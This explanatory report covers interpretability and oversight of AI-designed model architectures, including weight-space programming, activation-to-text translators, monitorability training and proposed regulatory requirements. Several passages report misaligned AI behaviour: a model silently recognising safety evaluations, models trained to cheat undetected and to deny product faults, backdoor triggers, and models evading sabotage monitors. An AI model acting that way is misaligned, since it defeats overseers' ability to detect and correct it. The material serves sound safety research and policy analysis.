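An audit like this also takes much longer than a depth calculation. People found the "Gold" example by studying the model's drafts, and Engels and colleagues list describing such behaviour automatically as an open problem. A developer could calculate the depths of several hundred AI-proposed designs in about an hour, but would have to train each one before auditing it, and so could probably audit only a few.

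## Could AI design systems that are easier to understand than today's?

Developers can use depth limits and audits to reject opaque designs, but they also need readable designs that are capable enough to use. AI systems might help in three ways. They could write a network's weights directly, so each weight has a known purpose. They could search for designs that are both readable and capable. Or they could translate opaque networks into words and train models to write more informative reasoning. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on small models.

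### Writing the weights directly

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In weight-space programming, a language model reads or writes another network's weights without training that network. Hindustan Times compares ordinary training to natural selection and the new method to genetic engineering.

In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote a network to play a miniature version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. Astra received the game's source code and wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, with no way to test them. The network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for the best network of the same shape that the MIT team had trained. The MIT team's training was probably poor, because another group has reported a score of 679 with a better-tuned version of the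 same method, although that group may have scored the game differently.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment three times for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The researchers also examined how one of Astra's networks played. Only 815 of its weights were nonzero. In the first layer, two units tracked which way the ball was moving and four predicted the column where it would land. The second layer moved the paddle towards that column. Its weights were as large as 1,000, so its units acted like switches. For example, if a unit multiplies the distance between the paddle and the landing column by 1,000, a gap of one column is enough to turn it fully on.

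Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra then separately translated the network into Python. They had the weights and the game's rules but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the researchers tested. The translations also showed that the network ignored the bricks. The method also worked on a network that scored only 1 point, producing a program that made the same mistakes as that network.

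This network is readable because Astra came up with a strategy first and then turned it into weights. That conversion hurt performance, and Astra's networks scored only half to two thirds as much as its Python programs. The Python program is a better choice for anyone who wants a readable Breakout player.

### Why written networks are still small

There is no short strategy for recognising handwritten digits, and the networks Astra wrote did badly at it. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about unrelated facts implies that a language model would be much harder still to write.

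*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested written networks on 20 families of unpublished games. The best written networks succeeded in 56% of attempts at levels the AI had not seen, while Python programs by the four strongest models succeeded in 97–100%. Networks trained on the levels the AI had seen solved at most 11% of the new ones. They also failed when the games' appearance changed, which lowered the written networks' success rate by at most 8 percentage points. So the written networks had captured something general about the games.

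However, the readable networks were fragile. They lost most of their success after the first step of ordinary training, and also after random changes to their weights that were no larger than that step. A developer therefore can't simply start with a readable network and train it to make it more capable.

AI systems may also choose architectures other than transformers when they write weights by hand. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), language models were given ten example science questions and could design any kind of network. None built a transformer. One design was more accurate than the best transformer written by the same language model, with about 1,800 times fewer weights, although transformers written by AI are much weaker than trained ones. According to *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), this line of work favours sparse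 structures that look up stored information, which could be easier to read than a transformer.

*Mixed Signals* (2026) notes that weight-space programming has so far worked on networks small enough for a person to read every weight. A leading model with 200 billion weights is about ten million times the size of the Breakout network.

### Repairing a trained model

Editing a small fraction of the weights in an existing model is more practical than writing all of them. The MIT team gave Astra a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that often repeated itself until it reached its token limit. In an initial test, 85 of its 96 answers reached the 32,768-token limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. Astra could analyse the weights with Python and run the model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a signal from layers 15 and 19 and weakened that signal by changing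 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH-500, a mathematics test | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Score on GSM8K, an easier mathematics test | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Mathematics answers that reached the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The edit probably let the model finish answers it could already work out, rather than teaching it any mathematics. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* cites a critic who found that the improvement shrinks sharply when the model uses different settings for choosing its words.

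A repair like this is still easier to review than ordinary retraining, which changes nearly every weight. Reviewers know which weights changed and have an explanation they can test. For example, if the edit works by stopping repetition, it should do little for a model that rarely repeats itself. The MIT team tried similar edits on such a model, Gemma 3 270M, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

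Without tests of this kind, a successful edit is weak evidence that the AI understood the network, because, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out, the AI may have found the edit by trying many possibilities. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing weights, found that AI models still can't patch or compress large language models precisely enough to avoid severe damage elsewhere. A developer would have to test an edited model about as thoroughly as a retrained one.

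### Rewarding readable designs

A search could also score designs partly on how easy they are to understand. In 2019, Zijun Zhang and colleagues did this for genomics with BioNAS, which searches for networks that make predictions from DNA. BioNAS scores each design on how well it predicts and how well it agrees with existing biological knowledge. If two networks predicted equally well, but only one responded to a short DNA pattern that a certain protein is known to attach to, the search would prefer that one. A biologist could also more easily interpret what else that network had learned.

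This approach works only where experts already know part of the answer. Nobody has a list of the patterns a language model should contain, so a search for better language models needs a more general measure of readability. One candidate is the number of connections in the model.

In most networks, every neuron connects to every neuron in the neighbouring layers, which spreads even simple ideas across many neurons. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao trained small "weight-sparse" transformers, in which nearly all weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need, leaving a small circuit.

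One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit worked in three steps:

1. One neuron detected that there was a quotation mark, and another registered whether it was single or double.
2. Attention found the opening mark and copied its type to the current position.
3. The model predicted the matching mark.

People can follow this as easily as a short program, even though training produced it. But Gao estimated that the model was at most as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, according to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, although nobody had compared the two directly. The researchers reported that sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability. Larger sparse models offered a better balance between capability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping them readable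 beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Reducing this penalty would suit automated research, because agents could measure both the loss and the size of the circuits. Networks may also not need to be so sparse. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Nick Cammarata argues that the jumbled neurons in early networks had several ordinary, mostly fixable causes. If so, agents might find changes that make neurons clearer with little or no penalty, as human engineers did by accident with InceptionV1.

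### How a search could game the score

People want to understand a network well enough to predict and correct it, and any measure of readability is only a proxy for that understanding. A search that tries thousands of designs will find some that score better on the measure without being easier to understand.

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and people can clearly describe what half of them do. If the score is the percentage of neurons with a clear description, a search could add 9,000 neurons that only detect commas. The score would rise from 50% to 95%, even though the 500 unclear neurons would be no easier to understand. Developers could make neurons that strongly affect the output count for more in the score, but then the search might spread an obscure calculation over thousands of neurons that each have little effect.

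Other measures have similar weaknesses. A network with few connections could pack more information into each one. A network that has to agree with expert knowledge could learn the expected patterns in an early layer and then make little use of them. The expert knowledge might also be wrong, and then the search would reject a design that had discovered something true. These problems can arise even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone, though a deceptive AI could exploit them.

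A test is harder to game if it measures how well explanations predict the effects of changing the network. The 9,000 comma detectors would not help anyone predict the effect of switching off one of the unclear neurons. Developers could also keep some measures out of the search and use them only for the final check. If the search's score kept rising but results on the final check didn't improve, they would know the score had stopped being useful. This protection weakens each time developers reject a design and search again, because they start selecting for designs that pass the final check too.

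### Asking an AI to read the weights

AI systems could also make existing networks easier to understand. Some can already get information from raw weights that would mean nothing to most people. Astra and Opus 5.5 were shown the networks that the MIT team had trained to play four simple games, and they named the right game every time. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the models did no better than chance.

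Most of that information came from the first layer. In these networks, each first-layer weight corresponds to one square of the board and one kind of object, so people can also see where things happen from a simple picture of the weights. The Turing researchers trained networks on three new games and found that Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. For example, it identified the nine holes in Whac-A-Mole but incorrectly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it.

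An inspector needs to know what a network does, and AI systems had even more trouble working this out for language models. The Turing researchers gave Astra the weights of two small models and told it that one had a hidden fault that made it write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra had to find the faulty model without running any code.

| Faulty model | Correct choices | Chance of doing this well by guessing |
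|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fault from the start | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Given the fault in extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |

Astra never found the keyword or worked out what it did. In another test, it had to pick which of two small sets of added weights contained a hidden harmful behaviour. It was right 17 times out of 32, about what guessing would achieve. This is especially discouraging for inspectors because a fault added to a finished model is likely to be the harder kind to find.

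### Translating internal activity into words

Researchers have had more success with a model's internal activity (its activations). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that Anthropic built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation vector into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

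This approach doesn't require knowing the correct description of a vector, which nobody knows. A description that leaves out something important makes the vector harder to rebuild, so training pushes copies of the model to reveal that information even if the original model would hide it.

Anthropic used the method to inspect Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But the method's translations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed the model recognising a test more than 5% of the time, though in most of them it almost never said so. Developers who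 read only its written reasoning would have been too confident in its good behaviour.

In separate tests, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translator did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true or understandable descriptions. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. Redwood's rules close the same loophole for systems that pass vectors through text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation. They also checked their main findings with other methods, and inspectors will have to keep doing so.

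The translations also lose detail. A 100-word description can carry at most about 2,200 bits, while a vector of 5,000 numbers can carry up to 80,000. A small signal that matters greatly for safety might hardly affect the rebuilt vector, so training would do little to make the translator include it in the description.

An advantage of the method for successor systems is that people don't have to work out the architecture first. Developers can train a new translator for each model, as long as the model passes information along in vectors that a copy can learn to describe. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

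### Training models to write informative reasoning

The extra stage of training that Bakker and Anwar propose works on the written reasoning itself. The model answers the same question several times, each time with its own chain of thought. The training then measures how much better each chain predicts its own answer than the whole group of chains does on average:

reward = log(p / average p) / length of the answer

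Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer after reading a particular chain. Suppose the model answers a question four times. The first answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so for an answer of one token, the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be 0, because reading a particular chain would not help an overseer predict the answer.

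A model could earn this reward by inventing a code in which, say, "however" means "I am about to cheat." A penalty for changing which answers follow from a given chain is meant to discourage this.

Bakker and Anwar tried the method on a coding model that had learned to cheat without revealing it, and on a customer service model that had learned to deny product faults.

| Measure | Before | After |
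|---|---|---|
| Coding answers that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating answers that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other coding answers that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Replies about faulty products that denied the fault | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| False denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheating in the coding tests therefore fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Much of the drop came from the model cheating less, which the training had not directly rewarded. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

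The method also made reasoning longer, which developers may not want to pay for. In a model whose reasoning had become shorter through training, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. When Bakker and Anwar applied the method to a model that had not lost monitorability, its average chain of thought grew from 71 to 115 sentences. The share of chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but this difference could be due to chance.

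*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three other training methods that generally improved monitorability, though the size of the improvement varied with the method, the model and the monitor. Two ways of scoring monitorability sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. A developer who trained successors for one score could therefore believe they were becoming easier to monitor even though the other score did not improve.

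All the models in Bakker and Anwar's recovery tests had problems that researchers created on purpose. Nobody has shown that the method repairs problems that arise on their own in leading models, or that its effects survive further training.

### Can understanding keep up with capability?

If AI systems speed up research on capability and interpretability equally, people might continue to understand AI about as well as they do now. Jakub Pachocki doubts that monitoring will keep pace. Anthropic has also changed its priorities, which suggests that its interpretability team can't wait for a complete explanation of how models work. Lindsey says the misbehaviour the team has to investigate already includes cyberattacks on real people and systems.

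A good argument on the other side is that interpretability experiments take little compute. Running a network takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about 6. Switching off one neuron in a model with 100 billion weights and running it on 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Even a small test of a new training method, with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰. With the compute used for that one test, agents could run 600,000 such experiments on the larger model.

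Much interpretability work is also repetitive. Some methods find millions of features in a model, far more than people can examine. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* argues that agents could be very useful here without being better than human experts. Agents could also practice on networks written by an AI, because researchers know in advance what each unit does and can check the agents' explanations.

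AI systems are getting better at this work. In the Turing researchers' tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 answers right. The researchers suspect this ability was a side effect of training for other skills, such as coding. If so, some gains in capability automatically improve the tools for understanding AI systems. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the ability probably appeared only because the model had learned from people's earlier experiments. If he is right, agents might be much less useful for architectures that people have never studied.

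Capability research also has the advantage that agents can tell immediately whether a change lowered the loss. In interpretability research, an explanation can be convincing but wrong, and someone has to design a test to find out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a Google DeepMind team has responded by choosing practical problems on which experiments can show progress. This makes the work easier to automate, but agents may then neglect kinds of understanding that nobody has found a way to test.

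No published study directly compares how fast AI systems are advancing with how fast our ability to understand them is improving. A laboratory could measure interpretability by hiding the same set of faults in each new generation of models and giving the best available agents and tools a fixed budget to find them. If the share they found stayed level or rose, understanding would be keeping up, at least for faults of that kind. Current evidence doesn't justify assuming that understanding will keep up. AI systems have made rapid progress at explaining tiny networks, but the best tools for large models remain unreliable, and those models are becoming harder to interpret.

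### Explanations that only another AI can check

Suppose an AI writes a million-page explanation of its successor's design, and a second AI confirms that the explanation is correct. Whether this gives people any control depends on what they can do with the explanation.

People can sometimes test an explanation without being able to follow it. Even if the Python version of Astra's Breakout network had been a million lines long, researchers could still have compared its moves with the network's in 49,189 positions. For a successor, people could ask the AI which part of the network causes a fault and what will happen if they weaken that part, then weaken it and check. If a series of these predictions proved correct, people could use them to correct the system without understanding how it works. The explanation might still fail in situations they hadn't tested.

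If people can't test the explanation, their control depends on the AI that checked it. They can measure that AI's reliability by hiding known faults in models. If they hide 100 faults and it finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 3% of faults of that kind. But they can't measure how often it misses faults that people would never think of, the kind an advanced AI designer is most likely to introduce.

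A second AI also adds less protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote most of the code for the Turing researchers' study, which evaluated models from the same two families. The researchers disclosed this and said that nobody had independently reviewed the code. Laboratories could use checkers with different training and keep them from communicating, but models that learned from similar data may still make the same mistakes.

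If an AI checker reports that a successor might be sabotaging its monitors, people can pause the successor without understanding the evidence, and a false alarm would only cause a delay. Relying on the checker is much riskier when it reports that a successor is safe. People would then give up a chance to intervene because of an argument they can't assess, and if the checker was wrong, they might not find out until the successor had caused harm.

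## What could developers be required to show before training or using an AI-designed system?

An AI checker's approval is weak evidence that a successor is safe, so developers would have to show more evidence. Companies, researchers and legislators have proposed several kinds of requirements, and a hypothetical case helps compare them.

Suppose a developer's best model has 100 layers and a pretraining loss of 0.76. One of the developer's AI agents proposes a looped version that runs every layer twice for each token. In small tests with equal training compute, looping lowers the loss by 3%. The same reduction would bring the full-size model's loss to about 0.737. The change takes a few lines of code, but it doubles the model's opaque serial depth from 8,600 to about 17,200.

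| Requirement | What the developer has to show | When | Who could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the design | The model can't do much reasoning outside readable text | Before training | Anyone who can see the architecture | Misses opacity that arises during training |
| Test of the result | A monitor catches the model when it tries to misbehave | After training, before internal use | The developer or outside testers | Comes late and covers only known misbehaviour |
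| Disclosure | How the design affects monitoring, and what the company's policy is | Regularly, including for prototypes | Outside experts, then the public | Doesn't stop anyone |
| Limit on progress | Monitoring is good enough for the next level of capability | Before crossing an agreed level | A regulator or other developers | Companies' figures are hard to compare |
| Rule for the research process | People can explain the change and undo it | Before the change enters a large training run | Engineers who didn't make the change, or auditors | A clear recipe can still produce an opaque model |

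### Rules on the design

The mildest rule comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. In its example, which is close to the imaginary case, a developer turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

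However, the recommendation applies only "all else equal", and the looped design has a 3% lower loss than the old one. The Forum also accepts that other considerations may override its advice. The imaginary developer could therefore adopt the looped design and still claim to have followed the recommendation.

A cap on depth would be stricter, but its effect would depend on the number chosen. The looped design would clearly exceed a cap of one and a half times the depth of the developer's current model. It would exceed a cap of 17,000, roughly the depth of the deepest open-weight model, by only about 1%, which is less than the difference between two ways of calculating depth. A fixed cap would also become stricter over time, because ordinary transformers are getting about 22% deeper each year. Even without loops, they would reach a cap of one and a half times today's depth in about two years.

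A ban on latent reasoning would be simpler, but it might not cover this design. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger started a discussion of such bans with *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), which uses another name for latent reasoning. One participant was mainly worried about architectures whose hidden chain of computation can grow without limit. The participant thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that these would become a problem, but that if they did, they could quickly become very dangerous. A ban on such architectures could be precise because they have an exact mathematical definition. But it would allow this design, because running the layers exactly twice keeps the chain limited.

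Another participant doubted that rules about latent reasoning could be both enforceable and effective, because the term is vague. Models also do more reasoning between words as they grow, even if their architecture stays the same, so a rule on architecture would not prevent this.

### Tests of the result

Hubinger proposes that companies agree to use a trained model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor noticing. Testers give the model an ordinary task and a harmful one that it must keep secret. The monitor is about as capable as the model and can use any interpretability tools the company routinely uses. The testers try to get the model to evade the monitor as well as it can, because they want to measure its ability to do so rather than its willingness.

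Hubinger argues that people who disagree about latent reasoning could still agree on this rule. The looped model will pass if better interpretability tools make up for the lost text. Otherwise, the developer can improve its monitoring or go back to the ordinary design. Hubinger suggests starting with a joint statement by the companies or some form of transparency, rather than a full ban.

Companies already depend on the ability these tests measure. Hubinger says the most important argument in the companies' risk reports is that current models can't sabotage anything sophisticated without getting caught, and that this argument depends heavily on the models' reasoning being readable. One commenter found the argument hard to accept after monitoring had failed to catch models in several serious incidents.

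A longer reply objected that the tests come too late. By the time the looped model is ready to test, the developer may have spent a billion dollars training it, and many employees will want to release it. Going back to the ordinary design would mean paying for another training run. The reply predicted that companies would settle for something cheaper, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability, and then argue about whether it had worked.

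Ambiguous results would make that argument worse. Suppose the old model evades the monitor in 2 of 200 attempts and the looped model in 6 of 200. If the two models were equally good at evasion, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time. Staff who wanted to release the looped model could attribute the gap to chance, while those opposed could point out that the rate had tripled.

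Testers also have to decide how hard to push the model, which Hubinger calls probably the trickiest part. Training a model directly to beat the monitor works as a test today, but may eventually be too severe, because almost any capable model might learn to beat it. Hubinger would instead match the pressure to evade monitors that the model would realistically face in normal training. Setting that level requires more judgement, which gives people who want the model to pass more room to influence the testers.

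A second objection in the same reply was that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour people already know to look for. An overseer who reads a model's reasoning may notice something nobody thought to test for. If the looped model wrote down less of its reasoning, the developer would lose some of those chance discoveries, and the model's test results might not change.

Another comment in the discussion defended testing afterwards, on the grounds that it is easier to persuade a company to abandon a design once there is clear evidence against it. But the evidence may take several generations to become clear. Suppose that models can now solve, without writing anything, problems that take a person 40 minutes, and that this time normally doubles with each generation but triples with a looped architecture. The first looped model might still score 40 minutes, the same as an ordinary one. Two generations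 later, looped models would score 360 minutes and ordinary ones 160. By then the developer's tools, hardware and staff might all depend on looping.

The longer reply proposes combining a rule on architecture with tests of monitorability. The rule would reduce disputes over test results and give interpretability researchers more time.

### Disclosure

The reply also suggested that companies could publish their test results instead of having to reach a pass mark. They would then have less reason to manipulate the tests, and they could report on experimental tests that are too unreliable to decide whether a company can use a model.

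Redwood Research has worked out a fuller version of this idea, in which companies would share three kinds of information:

- **Architecture:** the opaque serial depth of their models, or other facts that show how much hidden reasoning the design allows.
- **Evidence:** what they know about how different designs and training methods affect monitorability, including the results of tests.
- **Policy:** which designs they consider risky, what evidence would persuade them that such a design is safe, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

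These reports would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that the company uses only for research. The looped design would appear in a report once the developer had trained a large version, even if nobody outside the company used it, but not while it existed only in small tests. Redwood notes that developers lose less by abandoning a design at the prototype stage than later.

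Outside experts could verify the architecture figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. Employees could also report false claims to them in confidence. For the evidence on monitorability, Redwood wants experts to see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish what they find. It suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new method makes a leading model much deeper.

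Companies could also disclose whether a design change improves unwritten reasoning more than the gain in overall capability would predict. Suppose that, in the past, every 10-point rise in a model's overall score came with an 8-point rise in its score without written reasoning. If looping raises the overall score by 5 points, the trend predicts a 4-point rise in the unwritten score. A 9-point rise would suggest that looping especially improves unwritten reasoning.

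Redwood doesn't ask companies to report whether a person or an AI came up with a design. This makes sense if the only concern is how well people can monitor the finished model. But without that information, outsiders can't find out whether AI-designed models are harder to monitor than human-designed ones of similar capability.

Disclosure can fail if a company reports that its new model is twice as deep and harder to monitor but uses it anyway, or if it withholds the details outsiders need to judge the report, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Redwood accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property and would let them redact parts of what they publish. Even the depth figure reveals some, because competitors could infer from a sudden doubling that the company is probably using loops.

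### Limits on progress until monitoring improves

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a limit, defined by pretraining loss and other measurements, that none of them will pass until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The agreement would specify the first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, such as a replacement for monitoring chains of thought. They would then set further limits in the same way.

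The 3% improvement would lower the developer's loss from 0.76 to 0.737, still above a limit of 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities and weaker monitoring. Two more improvements of the same size would lower the loss to about 0.694, past the limit. A company that accepted AI-proposed changes as fast as they arrived might reach the limit quickly and then have to stop.

This kind of limit would catch progress that a limit on compute would miss, because the looped design lowers the loss without using more training compute. For this reason, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers to base limits on perplexity rather than compute.

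However, a limit on loss doesn't distinguish between ways of lowering it. If the developer could get the same 3% from better training data, without adding depth, that would count just as much towards the limit. So the limit would slow the developer down without directly making it prefer the more readable option. It might do so indirectly once the developer got close to the limit, because written reasoning doesn't count towards the loss. A developer that wasn't allowed to lower its loss any further would have a reason to rely more on written reasoning.

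Pachocki acknowledges four problems with using perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, it is hard to compare across companies, and nobody knows how low it can go.

A limit could be easy to evade because different companies' losses are hard to compare. Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the developer's model divides a piece of code into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, for a total of 760. A competitor's model predicts the whole piece equally well but divides it into 1,100 tokens. Its average loss is 760 / 1,100 ≈ 0.69, so it would appear to have passed the limit although it is no better. A company could use longer tokens to raise its average loss and make its progress look smaller.

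Microsoft avoided this problem when it published a loss of 0.819 for one of its models, because it used OpenAI's test data and method of dividing text. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested that other companies measure the loss per byte of text instead. Both models in the example would then get the same score. Companies would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

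It is hard to judge how much a 3% improvement matters because the minimum possible loss is unknown. Some of the loss comes from choices that no model could predict, such as the name a programmer gives to a file. The looped design removes 9% of the avoidable loss if the unavoidable part is 0.5, and 21% if it is 0.65.

Someone would also have to decide when monitoring had improved enough to pass a limit. In an essay described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI has since proposed that the criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Judging this would probably require tests like Hubinger's and lead to the same disputes over their results.

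In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing AI-led development by requiring a waiting period before companies use a powerful new model to develop a more capable one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the wait could be 60 to 90 days. This would delay the agent's proposal if the agent ran on a new model, and people could use the time to test that model for signs that it might tamper with its successor. But the agent could still propose the same design after the wait.

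Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate. In his scenario, six more generations of Claude follow the start of rapid self-improvement, and waiting 14 days after each would add only 12 weeks in total.

### Rules for the research process

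Before adding an AI-proposed change to its training recipe, a developer could also require readable code, ablations (experiments that remove one part at a time to see what each contributes), a named person who can explain the change, and saved earlier versions in case it has to undo the change.

Redwood's, Hubinger's and Pachocki's proposals don't include these rules, although Hubinger expects companies to reverse changes that damage monitoring. Researchers and companies have tried parts of the idea. Gupta and colleagues limited the length of AI-written programs, for example, and Anthropic reviews significant algorithmic advances before it uses them in training. Other industries have similar rules. In 2011, US regulators told banks to document their financial models in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works.

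The looped design would easily meet the requirement for readable code, but that rule would be more useful against a learning algorithm like Disco103, which a cap on depth would miss. A developer would need both rules to catch both kinds of opacity.

Ablations could show that the developer doesn't need the loop. Suppose the agent's proposal also included a new learning rate schedule and a learned number that controls how strongly each layer affects the result. The three changes give eight versions to test. If the other two changes lowered the loss by 2% without the loop, the developer could adopt them and give up only the remaining 1% reduction, with no increase in depth.

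The reviewers should also check that the comparison was fair. Running every layer twice roughly doubles the computation for each token. In a 2020 study of how models improve with scale, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that formula, doubling the compute for an ordinary model lowers its loss by about 3.4%. In this case, the agent trained both versions with the same compute. If it had trained them on the same amount of text instead, its 3% gain would be no improvement over an ordinary model trained with the same compute as the new design.

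The person responsible for explaining the design should have to show that they understand it, not just repeat the agent's account. Before the developer approves the change, that person could predict what will happen to the loss with one, three or four loops, and which kinds of problem will benefit most. Other engineers would then run experiments to test the predictions. Someone who found the agent's explanation convincing but didn't understand the design would probably make worse predictions than someone who did.

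This takes time, so the rule would work only if it were limited to the few changes that reach a large training run. It could also become a formality. A manager who has to approve 20 changes by Friday may sign off on explanations without testing them. The company would then have someone to hold responsible, but it wouldn't understand the changes any better.

Saving earlier versions is easy. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Going back is harder if the developer has already used the looped model to write training data, code or monitoring software for later models. The developer would also need a record of everything the looped model had produced and where it had gone. Without that record, the developer could return to the old architecture and still train the next model on text the looped model had written.

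### What it costs to stay monitorable

If the developer turns down the looped design, it has to get the 3% reduction in loss another way or do without it. An ordinary model would need about 84% more training compute to match that reduction, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula. That would add roughly $840 million to a billion-dollar training run. The formula is based on much smaller models, so the real cost could be very different, but the estimate shows why a developer would find an apparently small improvement hard to refuse.

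The developer could instead accept the higher loss and let the model write more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra compute it takes to replace a large model with a smaller, more readable one that reasons for longer. To study this trade-off, OpenAI trained a family of models, whose pretraining compute varied 100-fold, on the same reinforcement learning tasks in mathematics, science and coding. It then ran them with different amounts of reasoning and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal capability.

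OpenAI gave no general figure for this tax, but an example shows how it could arise. If a model with 400 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, it uses 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, at two per weight for each token. If a model with 100 billion weights needs 8,000 tokens for the same problem, it uses 1.6 × 10¹⁵, or twice as many. The user may also have to wait longer, and OpenAI did not include this delay in the tax.

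The tax might be lower in the imaginary case, because looping also takes extra compute. For the same money, the ordinary model could write about twice as many tokens. If that made it as good as the looped model at the tasks customers care about, the developer would gain little from looping except a lower loss. Nobody can tell without testing both models. OpenAI's results may not apply here, since it trained each model only once and tested the models on problems similar to the ones used in training.

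OpenAI found that it could monitor a model more easily by asking it follow-up questions about what it had done and reading its reasoning as it answered. A developer could limit this extra work to suspicious cases.

Competition makes all these sacrifices harder to accept. If one company refuses the looped design and its competitors adopt it, the cautious company falls behind and the world still gets models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies followed comparable standards. In Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI argues for shared standards so that no company falls behind by being cautious. OpenAI has less reason to publicise the drawbacks of common limits, but so does every company that might sign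 up to them.

An agreement among American companies would not cover the rest of the world. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Requirements that take little time or money, such as calculating depth or saving old versions, are easier to maintain without one because a company can meet them and still keep up with its competitors.

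### What law and existing commitments require

The European Union comes closest to asking about a model's design. Under its code of practice, developers report on monitorability to the AI Office, as Constantin describes. The AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of weights, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The imaginary developer would therefore have to record that its model runs every layer twice, and why.

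The act doesn't require developers to document whether a person or an AI made those choices. "It lowered the loss by 3%" might also count as a reason for a choice, even if nobody could explain why it did. The developer has to submit its safety report before putting the model on the EU market, but not before training it.

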